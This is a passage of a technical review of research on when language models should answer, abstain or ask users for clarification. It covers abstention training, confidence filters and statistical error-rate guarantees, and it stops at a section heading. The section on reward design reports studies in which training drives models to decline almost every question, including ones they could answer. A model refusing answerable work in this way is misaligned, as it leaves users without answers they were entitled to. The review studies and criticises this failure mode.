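When samples give different answers without such context, models sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain the differences. In one example, the samples named several actors for the same film character, and the model attributed this to film adaptations that don't exist. A user who knows of only one film can't say which version they meant. The model couldn't reliably name the actor and should have abstained.

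One of the three prompts makes this mistake likely. It instructs the model to group its samples and then suggest, for each group, a reading of the question that would lead to that group's answer. Models can nearly always produce such a reading, so they ask a lot of questions.

The models were poor at choosing which questions to clarify. Annotators judged 55.1% of the questions that OLMo2-7B asked the user about to be ambiguous, compared with 52.5% of those it answered directly. Gemini-2.5-Flash did better, with 63.9% against 53.6%. When it made the same choice without seeing its samples, 76.7% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous. Seeing the samples therefore made Gemini worse at choosing when to ask, although it helped the model choose when to abstain.

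Some of these errors may come from the dataset. The annotators gave only one answer, CBS, to a question about which channel shows the series *FBI*, although the channel depends on the country. A model that asked where the user lives would be counted as seeking clarification on a clear question. But for a question about the population of Venice, the annotators listed population density as a second reading, which few people would have in mind.

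Even with better labels, recognising an ambiguity would still be difficult because it often takes knowledge of the facts. A model that lacks this knowledge can miss a real ambiguity or see one that doesn't exist. The wording of the "Gimme Shelter" question doesn't suggest two answers, so a model has to know that a different singer performed the song on tour. The researchers suspect that people would struggle with such questions too.

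An invented ambiguity does less damage under BAG+ than it would otherwise. The user wastes a turn, but the model withholds its answer if the new samples still disagree. However, the user's reply can make the samples agree on a wrong answer. If the user guesses "the newer version", all ten samples might name the same wrong actor, and the answer would pass the model's check.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

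A model that can recognise an ambiguous question may still not ask for clarification when it has to answer one. *Knowing but Not Showing* compared ten models' judgements with their behaviour on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them when it had to answer. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% and asked about 0.3%. The model that asked most often, a small one from the Claude family, did so on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones.

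The paper attributes this to training, in which human raters reward answers that look helpful, so models learn to answer even when they could have pointed out an ambiguity. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Recognition of ambiguity is also weaker than these figures suggest, because the models labeled many clear questions ambiguous too. GPT-4o did so for 61.9% of them and GPT-4.1 for 51.8%. Averaged over the ambiguous and clear questions, the best of the ten models was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 also labeled as ambiguous about half of the questions that annotators had rewritten to remove ambiguity.

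If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask about 654 of the 1,000 questions, including 220 that were clear. Many users would give up on such a system. A model that hardly ever asks should ask more often, but not every time it judges a question ambiguous. All ten models are older ones, so current models may judge better.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them ask for clarification even less often. GPT-4o recognised 80.3% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous without the passages and 62.4% with them. The passages seem to have signalled that a question had an answer, though they could also have shown that it had several.

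### Removing the doubt instead of withholding

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, object to "I don't know" as a response to questions that have an answer. They argue that a system should find out why it is unsure and address the cause. If it lacks information, it should search for documents. If the question is too hard, it should reason step by step or pass it to a larger model. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user.

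They define the three sources of doubt by what would remain uncertain under ideal conditions. Here H is the entropy of the answer y, x is the question, d the right documents, c the user's clarification, θ the model and θ* a perfect model:

- **Limited ability:** H(y | x, d, c, θ), the doubt that the actual model still has when it has everything it needs.
- **Missing documents:** H(y | x, c, θ*), the doubt that even a perfect model would have without the documents.
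- **Ambiguity:** H(y | x, d, θ*), the doubt that even a perfect model would have without the clarification.

The definitions are clear, but a system can't calculate the last two because it would need a perfect model. It has to infer the source from its own behaviour, which BAG also has trouble doing.

To measure how well models do this, Liu and colleagues built ConfuseBench, a set of 650 cases from five datasets. They created cases of missing information by removing some of the documents a model needed. They created ambiguous cases by having GPT-4o remove details from clear questions, except in AmbigQA, which already had ambiguous ones. For limited ability, they chose questions that a model got wrong even when given the right documents.

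GPT-4o identified the source of doubt in 49% of cases, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, in 55%. Since 250 of the 650 cases are ambiguous, a system that always attributed the doubt to an ambiguous question would score 38%. Llama-3-70B did almost exactly that and scored 41%, identifying 97% of the ambiguous cases but only 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability.

For example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the system retrieves a document about classes in London. The model may then ask "Are you referring to London?" when it should search again. This is the same mistake as inventing film adaptations, except that the false reading comes from an irrelevant document instead of the model's own samples.

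In their remedy, the model first writes down the question it would need answered, called an inquiry. If the inquiry merely repeats the original question, the model probably lacks the ability to answer. Otherwise, the model receives a made-up answer to the inquiry and tries to give a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model that receives "New York" can easily reply "London", so the inquiry has many possible answers and should go to the user. If the inquiry is about a fact the model lacks, the model tends to repeat the made-up answer, and the system should search for documents.

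This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the source from 49% to 61%, and Llama-3-70B's from 41% to 55%. GPT-4o's final answers also improved, from 0.68 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-4o now asked for clarification too rarely, where before it had asked too often. When it identified ambiguity as the source, it was right 64% of the time, up from 41%, but it recognised only 36% of the ambiguous cases, down from 76%.

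The method also assumes that a model repeats a fact it can't check. If the model readily made up a second answer instead, its ignorance would look like ambiguity again.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better inquiries. They rewarded it when an inquiry, sent to a search system or a simulated user, led to a right answer. With GPT-4o still judging the source of doubt, the trained model's inquiries worked as well as GPT-4o's own, at 61%, up from 54% before training. Writing useful inquiries therefore seems easier to teach than deciding whether to send them to the user or the search system.

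### When the remedies run out

The argument against abstaining is convincing when the system has another way to get the answer. If a search would have found it, a system that says "I don't know" has failed its user. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* suggests that a model could search for information at the point where it now abstains, so BAG could adopt this approach.

Searching first doesn't take up the user's time, but the effect of the Wikipedia passages suggests a risk. A search about "Gimme Shelter" may find Clayton's name at once, and the system may then never check whether the question is about the tour. It would be safer to check for other readings whether or not the search succeeds.

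ConfuseBench can't show when a system should give up, because every case has an answer that one of the three remedies should lead to. Some real questions have no answer, and *AbstentionBench* classes these as fundamentally unanswerable. Liu and colleagues themselves reserve "I do not know" for questions such as what the weather will be in 2050.

Many questions also have an answer that nobody involved can find. If the museum never recorded its visitors in 1911, a search won't turn up the number, and more reasoning will only produce a more elaborate guess. The system can learn this only by trying the remedies that are worth the effort, and it should withhold the answer if none works.

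## Deciding outside the model or training the model to abstain

When no remedy is worth trying any more, the system has to determine whether the draft answer is good enough to release. Developers can use a separate program to score the finished answer and withhold it if the score is below a threshold, which is called selective answering. They can also train the model itself to decline, which is called abstention training. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two under the same conditions and found that the advantage of abstention training comes mostly from improving the model's answers, which ordinary training can also do.

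### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it examples. R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds the training questions that the model can't answer, then trains it to express uncertainty about them. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model trains on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version in which the model answered each question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

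These labels describe what the model knew before training, and they may not apply to other subjects. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions and then gave it school maths problems. It declined to answer 91.3% of them, although it had solved 83% before this training.

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, trains the model with rewards instead of examples, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the earlier payoff with L = 1, so the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions score higher, so the model learns to abstain more on that kind of question. If the group's other responses are right, it learns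 to abstain less. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions −1 as well, the model soon stopped abstaining.

TruthRL reports results on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 48.8% of the questions right and 43.5% wrong. Afterwards, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. On questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

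### Scoring a finished answer

A filter needs a confidence score for an answer the model has already written. Zhang and colleagues tested four estimators, including semantic entropy with ten samples per question.

**Average log-probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is −0.34, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.71. The score takes almost no extra computation, but it measures how predictable the words are. If the reasoning has settled on the wrong name, the model will likely give that name a high probability in the answer.

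**Asking the model.** The model receives a new prompt containing the question, its proposed answer, and a request to classify that answer as "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Researchers call this method P(True), or self-evaluation.

**A probe.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues took the activations h at the last token of the response and fitted a logistic regression,

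confidence = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are the fitted weights and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and access to the model's internals. After that, each score is nearly free.

### Why single scores mislead

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first model gives on average 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy over all questions but also a higher rate of wrong answers.

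Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold. The model that answers more often might also reach 99% if it released only its most confident 5% of answers. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers released.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at matched coverage. A model trained to abstain has a single coverage and risk, while a filter's coverage and risk depend on its threshold. They set the threshold so that the filter releases exactly as many answers as the trained model, then compare the share of each one's released answers that are wrong, a comparison that was missing for BAG+.

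### Better answers or better abstentions?

At the same coverage, a method can have lower risk because it produces fewer wrong answers or because it withholds more of them. Zhang and colleagues call the first answering ability and the second distinguishing ability.

Suppose the original model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A filter withholds 20 of its answers, 15 of them wrong. That leaves 25 wrong answers among 80, a risk of 31.25%.

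A model trained to abstain also answers 80 of the questions. Among these, training has corrected six of the original model's wrong answers and made two of its right answers wrong, a net gain of four. Of the 20 questions the trained model declines, the original model got 15 wrong. The trained model therefore gives 40 − 4 − 15 = 21 wrong answers, a risk of 26.25%. Its selection of questions to decline is no better than the filter's, so its lower risk comes entirely from the four extra right answers.

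In general,

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c,

where r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything and c is the coverage. A is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the answers given. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, also called rejection precision. For the trained model in the example, this is 0.4/0.8 − 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2625.

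One weakness of D is that an abstention is scored by the original model's answer. If the original answer was wrong, but training taught the model the right one and it declined anyway, D still counts the abstention as good, and there is no draft from the trained model to check.

Zhang and colleagues used three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, three sets of short factual questions, and the models had to answer from memory. Each model was trained separately on each question set, for a total of nine training runs. Another model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300 responses, and in nearly all its mistakes it rejected a correct answer.

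| Method | Average rejection precision |
|---|---|
| Filter using log-probability | 59.5% |
| Filter using self-evaluation | 74.8% |
| Filter using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

A filter using semantic entropy chose which answers to withhold as well as TruthRL did, without any training. A filter using log-probability was much weaker. On TriviaQA, its rejection precision (the share of withheld answers that were wrong) was only 43.8%. Withholding answers at random would have given about 40%, because the original Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of the questions wrong.

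TruthRL still had lower risk than the filters because its answers were better. Its net gain in right answers averaged 5.1% of the answers it gave and was positive in all nine combinations.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well and use a filter to withhold answers. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the same reward that removed abstentions in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Losing abstentions does no harm here because the filter decides what to release.

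The table compares average risk at matched coverage. Each row uses the coverage of a different trained model, so figures can be compared only within a row. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Untrained model with a semantic entropy filter | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
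| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.2% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL was more competitive, but TAPS beat it by 1.5 points on average and had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons.

That lead depends on Qwen3-8B, with which TAPS won all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. With the other two models, the methods were about equal. TAPS won eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons also overlap, since they cover three versions of TruthRL on the same nine combinations. None of the models has more than about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones could give a different result.

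Accuracy training can also damage the confidence scores that a filter relies on. On Llama-3.1-8B, it often made log-probability, self-evaluation and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training. Accuracy training still reduced risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, because the better answers usually outweighed the weaker scores.

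*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also reports its clearest gains from deciding outside the answering model, in this case Qwen3-14B. A separate copy of the model was trained to judge whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, this selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a self-evaluation filter calibrated on 500 questions. Four versions of reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, although each run used only 504 questions, too few to rule the approach out.

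Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA. It did worse when they used it unchanged on Natural Questions, where 43% of the answers it released were wrong. Under their scoring, the system would have scored higher if it had never answered. A filter outside the model still needs data that resemble the questions it will be used on.

### Changing how often the model answers

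A wrong answer does more harm in some applications than in others, so developers need to be able to change the threshold. They can do this in a filter by changing one number, but with TruthRL they have to change the reward for abstaining and train the model again.

In theory, changing the reward for abstaining should have a large effect on how often a model answers. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.25 when abstaining earns −0.5, and 0.75 when it earns 0.5. But when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage moved by seven points, but the model answered most often when abstaining earned the most.

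On Natural Questions with Qwen3-8B, TruthRL answered 50.5% of the questions and got 37.3% of those wrong when the abstention reward was 0. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, answering gains points only if risk is below 20%, so this model loses points. Raising the reward to 0.5 lowered coverage only to 46.4%, and risk was still 36.6%. TAPS also loses points at that coverage, but raising its threshold until it released only 17.4% of its answers brought its risk down to 19.2%, just below the 20% limit.

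Terven and colleagues put the required confidence in the prompt. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the coverage of two of their trained models by about two points on TriviaQA. The same change lowered the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%.

Wei and colleagues' own tests of TruthRL gave better results. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 increased the share of questions on which their model abstained from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%, which is a useful range. These figures appear to come from CRAG with retrieved documents, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models answered from memory, so the reward may work better in some conditions than in others. Each change to the reward still requires another training run.

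### Why training can end in refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this kind of training can drive a model to decline almost everything. Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer, and answers with probability p. Let v be the log odds of answering and v₀ their value in the original model. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

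p(1 − p) × [gain from answering − β(v − v₀)].

The last term comes from the KL penalty, which developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. β sets the strength of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. As the model stops answering, it gets less feedback about whether answering would increase its reward. The KL penalty should move the model back towards its original behaviour, but this effect shrinks by the same factor.

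This alone wouldn't stop a model from answering questions it can answer, because answering those earns points on average. The problem arises when the model's tendency to answer is shared across questions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. A training set has 60 hard questions with a 20% chance of success and 40 easy ones with a 95% chance. Answering a hard question loses 3 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.75, so answering everything loses 1.5 points per question. The hard questions push the shared tendency down, and the model stops answering the easy ones too. Its average reward still rises from −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

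Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7B model collapsed just as fast, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. These experiments show that collapse is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens, because the training sets were built to meet the conditions for it.

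Zhang and colleagues cite this work to explain TruthRL's narrow coverage, but the explanation only partly fits. TruthRL's models still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions, and Che and colleagues note that the method doesn't cause runaway refusal. One of Wei and colleagues' experiments looks more like a collapse. When they replaced the model that graded answers with a simple rule, TruthRL abstained on the vast majority of questions. A strict rule rejects many right answers, which makes answering seem worse than abstaining.

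GRPO's arithmetic may better explain the narrow coverage. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. These values are the same whether abstaining earns −0.9, 0 or 0.5, because the division cancels out the size of the gap between the two rewards. If abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, there is no gap and the model learns nothing from the group.

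This matches a separate test by Zhang and colleagues. With an abstention reward of −1, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further had little effect. The exact reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Che and colleagues prove that when answers are rare, the same division makes every penalty for a wrong answer act like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 then sets the threshold at 0.5 instead of the intended 0.82.

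Their remedy is close to TAPS. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, c. It earns α for a right answer, plus 1 − (Y − c)² for every answer, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After training, a threshold on c determines which answers to release.

The reward α must be greater than 1. Without it, a model with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.76 by reporting a confidence of 0.4, but could score 1 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, the first strategy averages 1.56 and the second still scores 1. In the experiments, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% under this scheme, whereas it stopped answering under the usual reward.

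### The case for abstention training

An abstention-trained model is simpler to run because it writes only one response, either an answer or "I don't know". Semantic entropy requires ten more samples for each question, and a probe requires access to activations, which a company using someone else's model may not have. The trained model's lack of an adjustable threshold matters less in an application where wrong answers are always equally harmful.

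TruthRL also reports results on a larger model than TAPS does. On CRAG, it cut Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3%, while right answers fell by less than a percentage point, so the model seems to have withheld very few answers it would have gotten right.

Training to abstain may also teach the model something that a filter misses. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold more of them. At low coverage, this combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA. However, it can't raise coverage, because the model drafts no answer to the questions it declines.

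Wei and colleagues didn't compare TruthRL with a filter on an accuracy-trained model, but their figures allow a rough comparison. On CRAG, their accuracy-trained Llama-3.1-8B got 60.3% of questions right and 39.5% wrong. To match TruthRL's 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, a filter would have to withhold 23.8% of the answers, and about 84% of those would have to be wrong. Semantic entropy reached that level in Zhang and colleagues' study, though on different questions and without retrieved documents. A good filter might therefore eliminate TruthRL's advantage over ordinary accuracy training.

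A system can get some of the benefit without training either the model or a filter. I-CALM, as Terven and colleagues describe it, asks the model for its confidence, tells it the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and instructs it to be truthful. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. The system withholds its answer if the model's choice changes, whether to "I don't know" or to another option. Models rarely picked "I don't know", but they often switched from one wrong option to another.

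Across four small models and four sets of questions, Second Guess reduced the combined share of wrong answers given and right answers withheld from 40.3% to 29.4%. About two-thirds of the answers it withheld were wrong. It still helped after fine-tuning, whereas an entropy filter lost most of its value because the models had become more confident. The method needs little enough computation to try first, but the test used only 100 questions for each model and question set, and it doesn't apply directly to questions without answer options.

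### Adding a clarifying turn

None of these experiments lets the system ask the user anything. The questions are short and have reference answers. Zhang and colleagues' grading instructions count asking which Obama the user means as an abstention, so a model that asked a good question would get the same credit as one that simply declined to answer.

A filter is easier to fit into a stop-loss rule because it can score the first draft and then a new draft based on the whole conversation. Developers would have to check that the second score is still reliable, since a probe fitted to single questions may not transfer to conversations.

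"I don't know" is less informative than a confidence score because it doesn't show whether the model's confidence was 0.65, where one clarifying question could be worth asking, or 0.2, where the system might as well stop. A model could learn to ask for clarification if its training rewarded useful questions, but TruthRL's reward covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

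## Setting the threshold to keep errors below a chosen rate

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a wrong answer may still be able to name an acceptable error rate, such as one wrong answer in 20. The threshold then has to keep the error rate at or below 5% on future questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method called CIC that chooses such a threshold using a test on questions with known answers and provides a statistical guarantee for it. CIC works with any confidence estimator and doesn't change the model.

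### From test questions to a threshold

1. The developer collects a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that resemble the ones users will ask.
2. The model answers every question. A confidence estimator scores each answer, and a grader marks it right or wrong.
3. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the answers that score high enough for release and how many of those are wrong.
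4. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, the rate the system would have over an unlimited supply of such questions.
5. Among the thresholds whose bound is no higher than the target, the developer picks the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, CIC reports that the target is unattainable.

The bound in step 4 allows for luck. If k of n released answers are wrong, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate b that solves

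Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, and the whole left side is the chance of k or fewer errors when the true rate is b. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Here is an invented calibration set of 1,000 questions with a target of 5%:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 98.75% confidence |
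|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |

At 95% confidence, the threshold of 0.8 passes. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 400 answers would contain 12 or fewer errors only 3.6% of the time. The threshold of 0.7 fails even though its observed error rate was 4%, because a true rate of 5% would produce a result at least that good about 18% of the time.

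Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, Hoeffding's, which is k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It is much looser at low error rates, giving 9.1% for 12 errors in 400 answers. With no errors, meeting a 5% target takes 59 answers under the exact bound and 600 under Hoeffding's.

### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With four thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 20%. Step 5 makes this worse because it picks the most permissive threshold that passes, and that threshold may have passed by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Each of the four bounds then needs 98.75% confidence, as in the last column of the table. The 0.8 threshold now fails, and the system releases 250 answers instead of 400.

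A less conservative remedy is to fix the thresholds in advance, test the strictest one first and stop at the first failure, as Kotte (2026) does in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* The developer can end up with a threshold that is too permissive only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test. That happens at most 5% of the time, so every test can use the full δ. In the example, 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the system uses 0.8 and releases 400 answers after all. The sequence has to start at a threshold that releases enough answers. If the first threshold released only one answer, the upper bound on its error rate would be 95% even if that answer were right, and the search would end at once.

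Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the Bonferroni correction but replace it with ordered testing in their implementation. However, their pseudocode tries every score in the calibration set at the full δ and continues after failures, so neither remedy applies. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample to the guarantee claimed for LEC, a related method that also fits its threshold to the calibration data. The counterexample shows that LEC's proof doesn't cover every kind of data, not that LEC fails on all of them.

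### How CIC performed

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA. They measured confidence by semantic entropy over ten samples, treating low entropy as high confidence. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are the CommonsenseQA results for a 5% target with the exact bound. The ideal coverage is calculated from each model's overall error rate.

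| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Risk | Coverage | Ideal coverage | Splits with no passing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 88% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 4.3% | 65.5% | 86% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 83% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 4.0% | 17.6% | 80% | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 77% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 69% | 86 |
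| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | – | – | 62% | 100 |

Loosening the target error rate to 10% raises coverage considerably, to 62.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 86.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Coverage also depends on the choice of bound. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% target on TriviaQA, no threshold passed for six of the seven models in any of the 100 splits.

Vicuna-13B shows a weakness of the guarantee. A threshold passed in only 14 splits, and the average risk in those splits was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee limits only how often the whole procedure ends with a bad threshold, so when thresholds rarely pass, many of those that do can be bad without exceeding the limit. A developer who tries one model after another until something passes could also end up with a threshold that passed by chance.

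The guarantee also depends on the grader. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, and by this measure Qwen2.5-7B got only 12.5% wrong. With Zhang and colleagues' grader, the same model got about 40% wrong. The studies may have used different questions and prompts, but a lenient grader could explain much of the difference. If so, many answers that Dong and Shinnou counted as right were wrong, and the true risk was above the target.

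### Earlier guarantees

The basic method comes from image recognition. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used the same exact bound but searched for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With 5,000 calibration images, this search needs only 13 tests, so the correction divides δ by 13 instead of by thousands. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier got about 6.5% of images wrong when it labelled every image. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

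Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, brought a related guarantee to language models. Conformal methods use a calibration set to limit errors without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. This one limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, whereas CIC limits them as a share of the answers released. If W of n calibration questions would get a wrong answer, a threshold passes when

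(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

W can only fall as the threshold rises, so the method needs no correction for testing many thresholds. In the invented example, even a threshold of 0.6 passes, because 43/1,001 is 4.3%, but 7% of the answers released at that threshold are wrong. A system that answered 100 of 1,000 questions and got 40 wrong would also meet a 5% target, although 40% of the answers its users saw would be wrong. The basic guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the target.

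Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took more care over grading. On a set of scheduling puzzles with long answers, they checked 100 graded responses by hand. A standard word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes, and a language model prompted to compare the answers made four. They used the language model and calculated that its mistakes could make the measured error rate up to five percentage points lower than the true rate.

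### Why coverage falls short of the ideal

The most efficient way to reduce risk is to withhold only wrong answers. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong, withholding 20 of them leaves 4 wrong among 80, which is exactly 5%. Kotte gives the general formula. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers, however good its confidence score is. The rest is the ideal coverage in the table of results. Qwen2.5-3B could have answered 80% of the questions but answered 17.6%.

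Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure this shortfall in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* as the accuracy of a perfect ranking minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers were right. A perfect ranking would put those six first and reach 100% accuracy at 60% coverage, but the threshold of 0.7 reached 83%, a gap of 17 points. At 80% coverage there was no gap, because the threshold of 0.5 released all six right answers and two wrong ones, which is the best any ranking could do.

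They trace the gap to five sources: noise in the data, such as images that people label differently; a model too weak to learn the task; ranking error, in which wrong answers score higher than right ones; uncertainty from a limited sample; and a combination of imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

Ranking error probably explains much of the difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama got more questions wrong overall but released more than twice as many answers, so its scores must have separated right from wrong better among its most confident answers. Sample size also contributes. The models in the table that always found a threshold had a risk of 4.1% to 4.4%, rather than 5%, because the bound needs a safety margin. A larger calibration set would narrow this margin and let the system answer more questions.

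Recalibrating the scores doesn't close the gap if it leaves the answers in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, made image classifiers' confidence more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the images. Most of their experiments used images or artificial data, but the argument about order applies to any threshold.

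Tied scores can make a target error rate impossible to reach. If the score is the number of samples that agree, all answers with full agreement get the same top score. If 8% of those answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold misses a 5% target.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A risk of 5% is an average over questions. It doesn't mean that each released answer has a 95% chance of being right.

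The average can also hide a group of questions with many more errors. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a single threshold for a 10% target and then moderately changed the mix of groups in the test questions. In 47% of trials, the risk within a group exceeded the target. They then set separate thresholds by subject and difficulty, with a Bonferroni correction across them. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this eliminated the violations in 500 trials for two of three models, but lowered those two models' coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

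The guarantee also doesn't ensure any coverage, so *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of abstention on changing data, recommends reporting coverage together with the number of violations.

### Questions unlike the calibration set

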